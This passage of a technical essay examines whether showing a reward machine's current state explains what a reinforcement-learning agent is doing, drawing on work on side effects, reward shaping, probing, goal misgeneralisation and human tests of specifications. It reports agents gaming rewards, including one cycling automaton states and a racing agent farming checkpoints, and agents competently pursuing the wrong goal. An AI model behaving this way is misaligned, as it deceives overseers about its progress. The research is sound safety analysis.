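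Small differences in value are also harder to learn. A move in the wrong direction on an open grid adds two steps, one out and one back. With a discount factor of 0.99, the wrong move's value is only 2% lower than the right one's, so a network with larger errors in its value estimates may rank it higher. With a factor of 0.9, the difference is 19%. A reader who sees only "fetch the coffee" doesn't know which discount factor the designers used.

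### Four cases the display does not distinguish

In each of these cases, a display that says the agent is carrying out the task would give the wrong impression.

| Case | What the agent does | State displayed | What a reader might wrongly infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loitering | Steps back and forth between two empty cells | Fetch the coffee | It is on its way to the coffee |
| Stuck | Pushes against a wall | Fetch the coffee | It is making progress and needs more time |
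| Unrecorded damage | Knocks over a vase while carrying the coffee | Deliver the coffee | The delivery is going normally |
| Risky shortcut | Carries the coffee along the edge of a stairwell | Deliver the coffee | It has chosen a sensible route |

*Policy Optimization with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2022) describes a case of loitering. The agent had to walk between an office and a coffee room forever, on a grid of two by five cells. The task formula did not specify how quickly it had to walk. Every action, including doing nothing, had a cost of 1, so the average cost per step was the same at any pace.

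Under the resulting policy, the agent stands still most of the time and occasionally makes a random move. These moves eventually take it to both rooms, so the policy satisfies the formula, but a single round trip takes an extremely long time. The automaton stays in one state while the agent waits, and a reader who saw that state labelled "go to the office" would wrongly think the agent was walking there.

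A stuck agent can produce the same display for a different reason. Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues (2024), in *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines*, trained agents in a Minecraft-like world to obtain either gold or a gem. One agent's reward machine allowed only the plan of building an iron bridge and crossing it to the gold. On one map, this agent still could not complete the task after 10 million training steps. In each failed run, its machine would have stopped in an unfinished state, and a display would have kept naming a subgoal that the agent was not going to complete.

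AI safety researchers usually call damage that the reward ignores a *side effect*. In the standard example from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a robot rewarded only for moving a box will probably knock over a vase in its way. Suppose there is a vase at (−1,0) on the coffee map. Three of the four shortest routes from the coffee to the office go through that cell. If the machine has no event for a broken vase, all four routes earn the same reward and produce the same display.

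An agent may also harm someone else's work. *Be Considerate* (2021) notes that objectives often leave out side effects, which may be good for one agent and bad for another. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) gives an example with two robots in a small maze. The first has to keep visiting two corners, on the assumption that the second keeps visiting the other two. A standard software tool produced a strategy in which the first robot moves into one of the second robot's corners and stays there for ever. This makes the assumption false, because the second robot can no longer do its job, so the first robot has technically met its specification. The tool calculated the strategy from the formula, without any learning, so the fault was in the specification and not in incomplete training.

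Risk is hard to see in the display because a risky route often succeeds. Suppose the seven-step coffee run passes a stairwell, where a fall would end the run without reward, and the 11-step run avoids it. If $p$ is the probability of a fall, the shorter route has the higher expected reward when

$$(1-p)\,\gamma^6 > \gamma^{10}, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p < 1 - \gamma^4$$

The agent should accept a risk of up to 3.9% with a discount factor of 0.99, and up to 34% with 0.9. A lower discount factor discourages loitering but makes dangerous shortcuts more attractive. The calculation counts a fall only as a missed delivery and leaves out the cost of repairing the robot.

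Voloshin and colleagues describe a similar choice in sending a packet between two computers. One route always delivers the packet but lets a hacker read it. In their test version, the other route delivers it safely half the time, and a hacker steals it the other half. An agent whose machine records only deliveries would favour the first route, and a reader who saw "deliver the packet" followed by "done" would have no reason to suspect that a hacker had read the packet.

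### Predicting a near-optimal agent

One reply is that trained agents don't usually behave like this. An optimal agent in "fetch the coffee" takes a shortest route to (0,0), so someone who knows the map can predict its progress, though not necessarily every move. This reply is good when there is separate evidence that the policy is near-optimal.

Discounted reward is more informative than a high success rate, which does not provide that evidence because the seven-step and 11-step runs both succeed. On a grid without walls, where the agent moves at every step, a detour always adds an even number of steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, the smallest detour, two steps, reduces discounted reward by about 2%, so a run within 1% of the maximum cannot have included any unnecessary steps.

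This check requires knowing the maximum. Toro Icarte and colleagues calculated it for their office map with value iteration, an exact method that suits small problems, and showed that agents using replay learned to solve the tasks optimally. In their world of moving balls, they could only compare each agent with the best run by any of their methods, which doesn't show how close that run was to the optimum.

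Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how researchers use saliency maps to explain reinforcement-learning agents and found that the explanations were often unfalsifiable. The explanation "This agent takes a shortest route to the coffee" is falsifiable, because one run with a detour would refute it.

All 12 shortest routes through the coffee are optimal, including those that break the vase, so knowing that an agent is optimal isn't enough to predict whether it will break the vase. Good results on the training maps are also weak evidence of how the agent will behave on a new map, where it may competently pursue a different goal.

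### Adding events

If the machine should respond to damage, the designer can make damage an event. In Toro Icarte and colleagues' coffee task, for example, stepping on a decoration in either unfinished state breaks it and leads to a terminal state without reward. Treating the vase at (−1,0) the same way would leave only one shortest route from the coffee to the office, down and then left. While the display showed "deliver the coffee", a reader could also infer that the agent had not broken the vase.

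This version needs only one failure state and two extra transitions. The machine grows much faster if the agent has to carry on after an accident and the machine has to record which objects broke. With $k$ fragile objects, each original state splits into $2^k$, so with ten objects the two unfinished states of the coffee task become 2,048. Recording only the number of broken objects would take 22 states. Either way, the labelling function has to detect every kind of breakage, and it may make mistakes.

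A designer could also add checkpoints along the route to shorten the stretches between events. But with an event for every cell, the automaton would track the agent's position and no longer summarise the run. Requiring the agent to pass the checkpoints in a fixed order would also dictate its route.

Methods that generate reward machines automatically may discourage extra events. In *ARM-FM*, Creus Castanyer and colleagues instruct a language model to check that each new machine uses as few states and transitions as possible. The model must merge all events that earn no reward in a given state into a single transition back to that state. This would remove an event such as "entered the storeroom", even if a reader would find it useful. The researchers also ask the model to suggest penalties for failures that the machine does not penalize enough, so the machine may still include damage if the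 model suggests penalizing it.

Nobody can list every possible kind of damage. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) relates this to the frame problem, a classic difficulty in AI caused by the many effects each action can have. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) adds that hand-written lists are usually incomplete and that more capable systems will be better at finding what they omit.

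An alternative is to penalise side effects in general. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) does this with attainable utility preservation, which penalises the agent for changing its ability to achieve other, randomly generated goals. Breaking a vase, for example, would reduce the agent's ability to achieve a goal that requires an intact vase. In the paper's experiments, one random goal was enough for the agent to avoid many side effects while completing its task. This may improve the agent's behaviour without a list of events, but the display still shows "deliver the coffee" whether or not the vase is intact.

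Some requirements cannot become events in the trace. Majumdar and colleagues add the condition that, at every point in a run, the second robot must still have some way to reach its corners. Their new algorithm finds a strategy that meets this condition by having the first robot wait for the second to pass. The condition concerns what could happen next as well as what does happen. Two strategies can produce the same trace even if only one leaves the second robot a way through, so an automaton that reads only the trace cannot check the condition.

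### Step costs and constraints

A penalty for each step discourages wasted time even without discounting. In Varricchione and colleagues' machines, the final transition gives a reward of 0 and every other step gives −1. With these rewards, the seven-step coffee run totals −6 and the 11-step run totals −10.

Step penalties can make failure more rewarding than success. If breaking the vase ended the run and gave a reward of −1 for that step, an agent that broke it at step 4 would earn −4, which is better than the −6 for delivering the coffee. The designer would have to add a separate penalty for the breakage, larger than the total step penalty the agent avoids by ending the run early.

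A penalty for each step doesn't make an agent hurry if its task never ends. Voloshin and colleagues' loitering agent lost 1 reward per step no matter how fast it moved. They solved the problem with a new formula that required the agent to reach the office in one step and then alternate between the coffee room and the office, taking five steps each way. Missing a deadline would have put the automaton into a failure state. Under this formula, the agent completed a round trip every ten steps.

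A constraint can exclude a dangerous route directly. In the packet example, the constraint "always be safe" rules out the route on which the hacker reads the packet. Voloshin and colleagues show that it is awkward to get this result from costs alone. If $R$ is the running cost after a delivery, $S$ the running cost after a theft and $p$ the chance of theft on the second route, that route is cheaper only if

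$$pS + (1-p)R < R, \quad \text{that is,} \quad S < R$$

The designer would have to charge more for a delivered packet than for a stolen one.

A constraint restricts only the aspects of behaviour it covers. One of Camacho and colleagues' examples is "If it's night time, stay in the shed until daylight", which they write as $\Box(\text{is\_night} \to \text{at\_shelter})$. An agent that obeys this rule stays in the shed all night, but it might stand still, pace or damage the walls.

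### Reward shaping

Reward shaping adds intermediate rewards to make a task easier to learn. In the potential-based version, the designer gives each state a number, its potential $\Phi$, and adds the discounted change in potential to the reward at every step:

$$r' = r + \gamma\,\Phi(u') - \Phi(u)$$

Toro Icarte and colleagues calculate the potentials by treating the reward machine as a small, separate decision problem in which every transition takes one step. For the coffee task with a discount factor of 0.9, the potentials are −0.9 for "fetch the coffee", −1 for "deliver the coffee" and 0 for any terminal state.

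The shaped rewards look odd. The agent earns 0.09 for every step on which it remains in "fetch the coffee", and 0.1 for every step on which it remains in "deliver the coffee". If it breaks a decoration, it earns 0.9 or 1, depending on the state. These rewards seem to encourage loitering and damage, but over a whole run the added terms nearly all cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big(\gamma\,\Phi(u_{t+1}) - \Phi(u_t)\big) = \gamma^T \Phi(u_T) - \Phi(u_0)$$

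The potential is 0 at the end of a finished run, which leaves $-\Phi(u_0) = 0.9$. In a run that never ends, the last term shrinks to 0, so the result is the same.

| Run | Value without shaping | Value with shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, 7 steps | 0.531 | 1.431 |
| Detour, 11 steps | 0.349 | 1.249 |
| Breaks a decoration | 0 | 0.9 |
| Loiters for ever | 0 | 0.9 |

Every value rises by the same amount, so potential-based shaping preserves the order of preference and leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. If 12 routes were optimal before shaping, the same 12 are optimal afterwards, whether or not they go through an unrecorded vase. Shaping may still help an agent learn to stop wandering. In Toro Icarte and colleagues' experiments, it helped the flat agents on grids but not in continuous environments.

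Other forms of shaping can make things worse. For comparison with their own method, Voloshin and colleagues tested agents that were penalized less whenever the automaton moved to a new state. They warn that such an agent has an incentive to cycle through the automaton's states instead of completing the task. A display would then show frequent changes of state, which a reader could easily mistake for progress. Turner and colleagues mention a real example from a racing game, in which an agent rewarded for progress collected the rewards at checkpoints and did not finish the race.

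### Machines that leave more choices open

Most of these remedies narrow what the agent may do, but Varricchione and colleagues build a reward machine that allows every plan for reaching the goal. They do this because a machine that prescribes one order of events may prevent the agent from using a faster one.

The designer first describes each high-level action, its preconditions and its effects. To build a bridge, for example, the agent can take wood and iron to a factory, or wood and grass to a toolshed. Planning software then finds all the partial-order plans, which fix the order of two actions only where it matters. The bridge task has two plans, one for each kind of bridge. Each lets the agent collect its two materials in either order, so there are four possible sequences. The machine has an initial state, a state for each distinct partly completed sequence, and a final state for the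 finished bridge. It has nine states in total, compared with four for a machine that allows only one sequence.

Varricchione and colleagues prove that the best policy for such a machine is at least as good, from every starting position, as the best policy for a machine with a single plan. If the designer's description includes all the events that a fastest solution needs, the best policy also completes the task in the fewest steps. The proof relies on the larger machine allowing everything the smaller ones allow.

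The tests covered three tasks, each with ten maps of 41 by 41 cells. The agents with the permissive machine did best on all three. In the example where the agent limited to the iron bridge never completed the task, the agent with the permissive machine obtained a gem in 60 steps, and an agent whose machine allowed only reaching the gold by a rope bridge took 63. However, the agents with the permissive machine learned more slowly in every task, and in the worst case the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of high-level actions.

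The permissive machine is less informative because its initial state does not show whether the agent will collect wood, iron or grass first. A single-sequence machine would show it, but only by imposing an order the task does not require. Neither kind of machine determines how the agent moves between events.

### What an unchanged state rules out

Suppose the display has shown "fetch the coffee" since the start of a run. If the labels are right, the agent has not picked up the coffee, and the whole task remains. If breaking a decoration leads to a failure state, the agent has not broken one either. But it may have visited the office ten times, because visits without the coffee don't change the automaton's state.

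Someone who also knows the map and the time can infer a little more. The coffee is three steps from (2,1), so no agent can reach it in two. After two steps, the display is therefore the same for an agent heading straight for the coffee, a loitering agent and a random one. If the display still shows "fetch the coffee" after step 3, the agent has not taken a shortest route.

A direct agent leaves the state as early as possible, so the state is never more likely to stay unchanged with a direct agent than with any other. An unchanged state can therefore be evidence against the claim that the agent is heading straight for the coffee, but never for it. It also doesn't show whether the agent is moving, has damaged something without triggering an event, or is about to fall down the stairs.

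## Whether the policy stores and uses the automaton state

The fourth premise is that the policy's choices depend on the automaton state. An agent can earn the full reward on the coffee map even if its choices don't depend on that state. The direct seven-step run from (2,1) never visits a cell twice, so a policy with one fixed move per cell (left at (2,1), left at (1,1), down at (0,1) and so on) delivers the coffee by a shortest route, although it would make the same moves in any automaton state.

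What needs testing depends on where the policy could get the state from.

| Who tracks the state | Example | Is the state present in the policy? | Does the policy use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, which passes it to the policy | *ARM-FM*, which supplies the state's instruction | Yes, as an input | Needs testing |
| The policy, which has to work it out from its history | Allchin's agents | Needs testing | Needs testing |
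| Only an observer | An agent without memory that sees only its coordinates | No | No |

Even an agent without memory can respond to what it currently observes. If its camera shows a cup in its gripper, it can act on the cup without any record of the past.

### Presence and use

To check whether a network stores a state, researchers usually train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the state from the network's internal activity. If the probe predicts accurately on new runs, the information is present, but the network may not use it. For example, a network that processes camera images might register the colour of the floor at every step without the colour ever affecting a move. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) makes the same point about probes in general.

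To test whether a network uses information it stores, researchers alter that information and check whether the output changes to match. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) discusses a network that had learned to predict legal moves in a board game. Researchers could use probes to read the position of the pieces from the network's activity. They changed this internal record without changing the list of earlier moves, then checked whether the network predicted moves that would be legal on the altered board.

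*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the idea to an agent that moves around a grid. Probes had found activity patterns representing the agent's plan for each square, such as to move down from it or never step on it. The researchers added the "never" pattern to the squares of a short route and a direction pattern to another square. Such edits changed the agent's behaviour over whole episodes.

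Damaging a network's memory at random would also change its actions, so researchers compare each edit with a random one of the same size.

### Agents that never see the state

Allchin measured the agent's reward and its knowledge of the automaton state separately. Each task is a small automaton that reads a string of symbols. At each step, the agent has a 50% chance of choosing the next symbol; otherwise the environment picks one at random. The agent sees all the symbols but never the state, and it receives a reward of 1 if the automaton ends in an accepting state. In the parity task, for example, the automaton accepts strings with an even number of 1s.

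Because the automaton is known, the best possible success rate can be calculated exactly. Write $V(q,r)$ for the chance of success from state $q$ with $r$ steps left, $p$ for the agent's chance of choosing and $\delta(q,a)$ for the state that follows $q$ after symbol $a$. With no steps left, $V$ is 1 in an accepting state and 0 in any other. Before that,

$$V(q,r) = p \max_a V(\delta(q,a), r-1) + (1-p)\, \mathbb{E}_a V(\delta(q,a), r-1)$$

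where $\mathbb{E}_a$ averages over random symbols. In the parity task, an agent that controls the last step can always finish on an even count, and otherwise it succeeds half the time. The best rate is therefore $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$. Random play succeeds half the time, or 0.67 of the best. Allchin reports all rewards as a share of the best in this way.

The second measurement is a linear probe of the agent's network. Guessing the most common state can already give high accuracy, so Allchin counts only the improvement over that guess:

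$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{majority}}{1 - \text{majority}}$$

If the most common state occurs half the time and the probe is right 80% of the time, recovery is 0.6. A further control checks whether the probe is powerful enough to fit arbitrary labels.

The third measurement tests the network's capacity. Allchin trained the same type of recurrent network directly to identify the automaton state, and it was right every time, even on strings four times as long as those in training. So when an agent with this network failed to learn the state from reward, the network's size was not the reason.

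### Three factors that affect what the agent learns

The first factor is the strength of the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the network. The table compares A2C, a simpler algorithm, with PPO, a stronger and widely used one. In the second task, the string must be a binary number divisible by three.

| Task | Algorithm | Reward (random play) | Probe accuracy above guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
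| Parity | A2C | 0.66 (0.67) | +0.01 |
| Parity | PPO | 0.79 (0.67) | +0.13 |
| Divisible by three | A2C | 0.51 (0.48) | +0.02 |
| Divisible by three | PPO | 0.96 (0.48) | +0.34 |

With five times as much training, A2C reached a reward of 0.95 on divisibility by three, and its probe result rose to +0.34. On parity it stayed at the level of random play.

The second factor is whether any symbol merges states, meaning that it takes two different states to the same one. No symbol does this in the parity task, because a 1 swaps even and odd and a 0 leaves them as they are. Allchin calls this kind of automaton a permutation automaton. If the task is instead to end on a 0, each symbol sets the state regardless of what came before, so the agent can forget everything but the last symbol.

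Allchin tested this on 153 new, randomly generated automata, counting a recovery below 0.5 as a failure to learn the state. The agents failed on 86 of the 103 permutation automata and on 20 of the 50 others. With a more flexible probe, 103 of these 106 cases still counted as failures. With any threshold between 0.3 and 0.7, the agents failed on between 75% and 87% of the permutation automata.

A possible reason is that random symbols hide the effect of early moves. Suppose the agent chooses a symbol in the parity task and the environment picks the next one at random. Even and odd are then equally likely whatever the agent chose, so the final reward carries no information about its choice. For an agent that does not yet react to the symbols it sees, Allchin proves that the learning signal for a move with $s$ steps left is at most proportional to $p^s$. With $p = 0.5$ and ten steps left, $p^s$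 is about 0.001.

The coffee task is not a permutation automaton, because the event *coffee* leads to the state "deliver the coffee" whether or not the automaton was already there. Allchin also extracted automata from seven real process logs, including logs of loan applications and hospital billing. None was a permutation automaton, and agents could learn all of them. The warning therefore applies mainly to tasks that involve counting, and less to reward machines that track completed steps. But the 20 failures on other automata show that merging states does not guarantee that agents can learn the task.

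The third factor is how much the observations reveal about the automaton state. In a task about divisibility by five, Allchin added a symbol at each step that identified the state 10% of the time and was noise otherwise. The reward rose from 0.50 to 0.90 and the probe result from +0.14 to +0.38. Also training the network to predict the added symbol raised these to 0.93 and +0.47.

### When reward and knowledge of the state come apart

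Low reward can have different causes. In a task where the string had to end in 1000, the agent's reward was only 0.41, but the probe beat guessing by 0.62, so the agent's network held the state even though the agent played badly. In a task based on the check digit in product barcodes, the agent also fell far short of the best reward, but the probe did no better than chance.

Agents rarely earned a high reward without learning the state. They failed to learn it on 106 automata, and their average reward reached 0.85 on only two of those. A high reward is better evidence that an agent has learned the state in these tasks than on the coffee map, because Allchin excluded tasks that random play could solve and the random symbols prevent the agent from relying on a fixed sequence of moves.

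Allchin also tested whether policies used the state, by editing the network's activity to represent a different state and checking whether the agent's preferred symbol changed accordingly. Seven policies with extra training to predict the state did use it. Their preferred symbol changed accordingly in 32% to 68% of cases, compared with 0% to 21% for random edits of the same size. Five other policies were trained only on reward, in a task where the string had to end in 101. In three of them, the symbol changed more often than it did under random edits, in up to 47% of cases, but in the other two it did not. A probe could read the state in this task, so its success didn't show whether a particular policy was using the state.

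In a smaller experiment, one copy of the language model Qwen2.5 improved at first while training on a counting task, then collapsed to 6% of the best possible reward, which is worse than random play. The probe could still identify the state with 78% accuracy, compared with at most 20% by chance.

### A probe of the predictor's memory

*Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (Brozovich, Zhang and Ying, 2026) reports much higher probe accuracy. Its agents also work without the automaton. One network, the predictor, takes the history of the run as input and estimates the probability that the agent will complete the task. A second network, the actor, chooses the action based on the current situation and the predictor's internal features.

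After training, a linear classifier recovered the automaton state with 99.63% and 99.55% accuracy in two tasks for a simulated four-legged robot. In a grid task, where the agent had to do one errand several times and then another the same number of times, accuracy was 94.12%, with a spread of 10.30 points between training runs. These raw accuracies don't show how well a classifier would do by always naming the most common state.

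The classifier read the predictor's memory, but the actor chooses the actions. The result shows that the automaton state is available close to where the agent makes its decisions, but it doesn't show that the decisions depend on that state.

The agents' success is better evidence that the policy uses the state. In the grid task, the actor has no memory of its own, and its position doesn't reveal how many errands it has done. In four of five training runs, the agent learned to do each errand nine times, so the actor must have been using some information about the past from the predictor's features. That information could be the full state or a simpler signal correlated with it. To find out, researchers could edit the features so that the classifier output a different state, and check whether the agent switched errands. Brozovich and colleagues don't report such a test.

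The predictor's output can provably distinguish automaton states if each state has a clearly different chance of success in any given situation. This condition may fail once an agent becomes good at its task. An agent that always delivers the coffee has a 100% chance of success both before and after picking it up, so a perfect prediction would be the same in both states.

### Swapping the state input

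If the policy receives the state as an input, testing use is simple. Keep the agent in the same cell, change the input from $u_0$ ("fetch the coffee") to $u_1$ ("deliver the coffee") and compare the action probabilities:

$$\Delta(s) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_a \big|\pi(a \mid s, u_0) - \pi(a \mid s, u_1)\big|$$

The result is 0 if the swap makes no difference in cell $s$, and 1 if the policy never takes the same action in both states. The result to expect depends on the cell.

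| Cell | Best moves without coffee | Best moves with coffee | Must an optimal agent act differently? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2,1) | left, down | left, down | No |
| (2,−1) | left, up | left | No |
| (−1,0) | right | left, down | Yes |
| (−2,−1) | right, up | left | Yes |
| (0,−1) | up | left | Yes |

At the start cell, (2,1), an optimal agent may act the same with or without coffee, so a result of 0 there doesn't mean the agent ignores the state. At (−2,−1), an agent with coffee should step left into the office, and an agent without it should turn round. Of the open-grid cells where the agent still has to move in both states, only six have no move that is best in both: (−3,0), (−2,0), (−1,0), (−2,−1), (−1,−1) and (0,−1). The test therefore has to cover many cells, including those between the coffee and the office.

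The policy with one fixed move per cell scores 0 everywhere. It earns the full reward from (2,1), but if it starts at (−1,0) without coffee, it goes left, away from the coffee. Starting training runs from many cells would expose this mistake and give the agent an incentive to use the state.

The agent's response to the swap could also be arbitrary. An agent that starts at (2,1) and takes shortest routes never stands at (−2,−1) without coffee, so the network may have had little training on that combination. Training on replayed experience helps because it exposes the network to unusual combinations. Without replay, the agent might fail to turn round only because the network had little training on that input.

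A swap can also produce contradictory inputs. If the camera shows a cup in the gripper while the state input is "fetch the coffee", the policy may rely on the cup in the image, which shows that it has coffee, instead of the automaton state.

A recurrent policy may have no automaton-state input to swap. A tester can instead bring the agent to (−1,0) by routes that pass through the coffee and routes that go around it, then compare its next moves. The tester needs several routes of each kind because the agent might be responding to something else about its history, such as the number of steps.

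### Moving the coffee

A policy can depend on the automaton state without seeking the coffee. It might have learned to go to cell (0,0) in one state and to the office in the other. Moving the coffee can expose such a policy. It can also expose the agent described earlier, which heads only for the office and picks up the coffee by accident.

Suppose the coffee is now at (2,3), two cells above the start. An agent that seeks coffee goes up and can deliver it in 11 steps, while one that seeks only the office goes left or down and arrives at step 7 without coffee.

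The test is fair only if the agent can see where the coffee is. In the original task it observes its own coordinates but not the coffee's, so even a perfectly trained agent would go to (0,0). An agent trained with replay might then keep stepping off that cell and back onto it, because arriving there always produced coffee in training.

The new position should also be away from the agent's usual routes. If the coffee moved only to (1,0), 10 of the 21 shortest routes from the start to the office would still pass through it. An agent that chose among the 21 routes at random would pick up the coffee almost half the time without seeking it.

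### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports tests of this kind. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a trained agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. In the paper's main example, the platform game CoinRun, the agent dodges obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end. A reward machine for this game could have a single unfinished state, "get the coin", and a display of the current state would still show "get the coin" while the agent ran past it.

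An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes touch it by accident, so the researchers also measured how often agents hit an invisible one. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. Skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain the difference, so the result doesn't establish that the standard agent was seeking the coin.

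More varied training helps. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them in any position. But *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) still found the problem in grid worlds with randomised training levels. Methods that select levels by regret, the gap between the agent's result and the best possible one, were more robust.

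An agent can also keep pursuing a subgoal after it stops being useful. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent needed keys to open chests and earned reward only for opening the chests. It trained on levels with twice as many chests as keys. On levels where keys were plentiful, it went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest, although half were useless. A reward machine might show "open a chest" as soon as the agent had a key, while the agent would still be collecting keys.

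Value estimates may not reveal the real goal either. In CoinRun, the part of the network that estimates value gave its highest values next to the wall at the end of the level, whether or not there was a coin. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent walked through it and kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. The policy was just moving right, even though the value estimates were highest near the wall.

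The goals agents learn can be fairly consistent. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular shape and colour in small mazes. Most trained on one object and then on another. The researchers then offered each agent two objects at a time, in 276 pairings, and scored each object based on the agent's choices. In 89.73% of the pairings not used to calculate the scores, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often.

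Preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second stage, even for features that the second target lacked. The reward machine for the second task would not represent these preferences.

### Automata extracted from the policy

Another approach is to build an automaton from the policy itself. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, introduced a method for trained recurrent networks:

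1. Run the policy and record its memory and its processed observations at every step.
2. Train two small networks to compress these records into short codes made up of −1, 0 and 1, and to reconstruct the originals from the codes.
3. Insert the two networks into the policy, so that its memory and observations have to pass through the codes. If performance drops, train the new policy to match the original's action probabilities.
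4. Run the new policy, list the codes and the transitions between them, and merge equivalent states.

The resulting automaton has an action attached to each state. In test tasks where the researchers knew the right automaton, the method nearly always found it. It also produced small automata for several Atari games. The one for *Pong* had as few as three states and ten types of observation. Each observation led to the same action whatever the previous state, so the policy made no real use of its memory. In *Bowling* and *Freeway*, the policies followed a fixed sequence of actions regardless of what was on the screen.

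The extracted automaton can differ from the original policy in rare situations. In *Breakout*, the original policy scored 773 and the extracted automaton scored 423 at best, because it failed to press the fire button after clearing the first board.

In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021) found that the smallest automaton was often hard to interpret, because merging equivalent states grouped very different moments of a game. They kept the larger automaton and simplified only its diagram, for instance by drawing a fixed sequence of states as one arrow. The simplified diagram kept the decision points, where the next state depends on what the agent observes.

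The researchers then removed branches from each decision point and checked whether the score fell. In *Pong*, the policy chose between three loops of actions at the start of each round. The choice depended on a tiny difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds, and a single loop did just as well. In all seven Atari games, the researchers could remove every such choice without lowering the score. The games were deterministic, so fixed sequences of actions were possible. In a lunar-landing task with random variation, they had to keep most decision points.

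So a policy can use information that it doesn't need. This could also happen in a swap test on the coffee map. If an agent at (2,1) goes left in one automaton state and down in the other, its choice depends on the automaton state, even though both moves are equally good in either state.

### From extracted automata to robot controllers

In more recent work, the automaton helps to control the robot. Pan, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies*, start with recordings of demonstrations or of an existing policy. Their software groups similar observations into symbols, uses a recurrent network to summarise the history at each step and treats histories with similar summaries as one state. Each transition stores the average action from the recordings, $a^{\text{base}}_t$. A second network then adds a correction:

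$$\hat{a}_t = a^{\text{base}}_t + \pi_\psi\big(q_t, \phi_\theta(o_t), a^{\text{base}}_t\big)$$

The automaton's state is $q_t$, and the processed observation is $\phi_\theta(o_t)$. The state affects the action directly through the stored average, but the correction can be large enough to override it. A GPT model gave each group a readable name, such as "Hold", based on typical examples from that group.

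In a peg-insertion task, the original policy succeeded 86.7% of the time and the new controller 85.6%. The results differed more when Pan and colleagues built an automaton from FLOWER, a large pre-trained robot policy. On one set of five-step tasks, FLOWER completed all five steps in 15.9% of attempts and the new controller in 28.2%. The improvement is useful, but it also shows that the new controller behaves differently from FLOWER. The automaton describes part of the new controller and may describe FLOWER poorly.

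### Comparing the two kinds of machine

| | Reward machine | Automaton extracted from a policy |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The task | The policy's internal activity or behaviour |
| Input | Events | Types of observation |
| Output | Reward | Actions |
| Effect of retraining the policy | None, if the task stays the same | Its states and transitions may change |

An extracted automaton is closer than the reward machine to what produces the behaviour, but its states need not match the stages of the task. For the coffee agent with one fixed move per cell, the extracted automaton would show no use of memory, even though the reward machine has separate states for "fetch the coffee" and "deliver the coffee".

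Some methods infer a reward machine from a policy, including those in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025) and the later work by Shehab and colleagues. The later work needs no record of rewards, events or automaton states. These methods would also have trouble with the fixed-move agent. Its action in a given cell never varies with its history, so its behaviour would not show that the task has more than one state.

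A researcher could compare an extracted automaton with the task's reward machine by running both on the same episodes and counting which states occur together. If each extracted state occurred with only one reward-machine state, this would suggest that the policy's memory tracks the task, although a coffee agent that always starts at (2,1) could produce the same pattern just by counting its steps, because it always picks up the coffee at step 3. Varying the starting cell would show whether the match depended on the coffee or on the step count.

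## What people learn from such explanations

The fifth premise is that the reader gains something from seeing the state, such as better predictions of the agent's next move or an earlier warning of trouble. This can be false even when the state is correct and the policy depends on it, and only experiments on people can test it. No published study appears to have shown people the current state of a reward machine and measured what they learned from it. The closest experiments tested how well people understood task formulas, messages about an agent's chosen subtask, and explanations drawn from an agent's behaviour.

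### Judging a specification

Many reward machines start out as temporal-logic formulas, which researchers often describe as interpretable. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) reviewed papers from 2012 to 2022 and found 25 that made this claim. Three of them cited relevant social-science research, but none used that research in its method, and none tested the claim on people.

The researchers then ran their own test with 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods, mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems. The test used a game of capture the flag on a grid, in which the blue team had to bring a flag home while avoiding the red players, who never moved. Each participant saw 30 starting positions, each with a specification that limited the plans blue could follow. The specifications used signal temporal logic, a relative of linear temporal logic that adds time limits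 and numerical thresholds. Participants had to decide whether every permitted plan would win, some permitted plan could lose, or no plan could meet the specification.

Participants were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three answers would give 33%. However, half of the specifications were valid, so someone who approved every one would have been right about half the time, more often than the average participant.

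The participants leaned towards approval. They were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan.

Some specifications appeared as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. Participants preferred the English text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. Participants familiar with formal methods were somewhat more accurate, but they were overconfident, reporting about the same high confidence whether they were right or wrong.

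In a follow-up also called *STL* for short, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested whether working through examples would help. They split 55 people into three groups and had two of the groups draw paths for the blue player. These participants had to draw three winning paths that met a specification before approving it, or one losing path that met it before rejecting it. One of the two groups also received automatic feedback on whether its paths met the specification.

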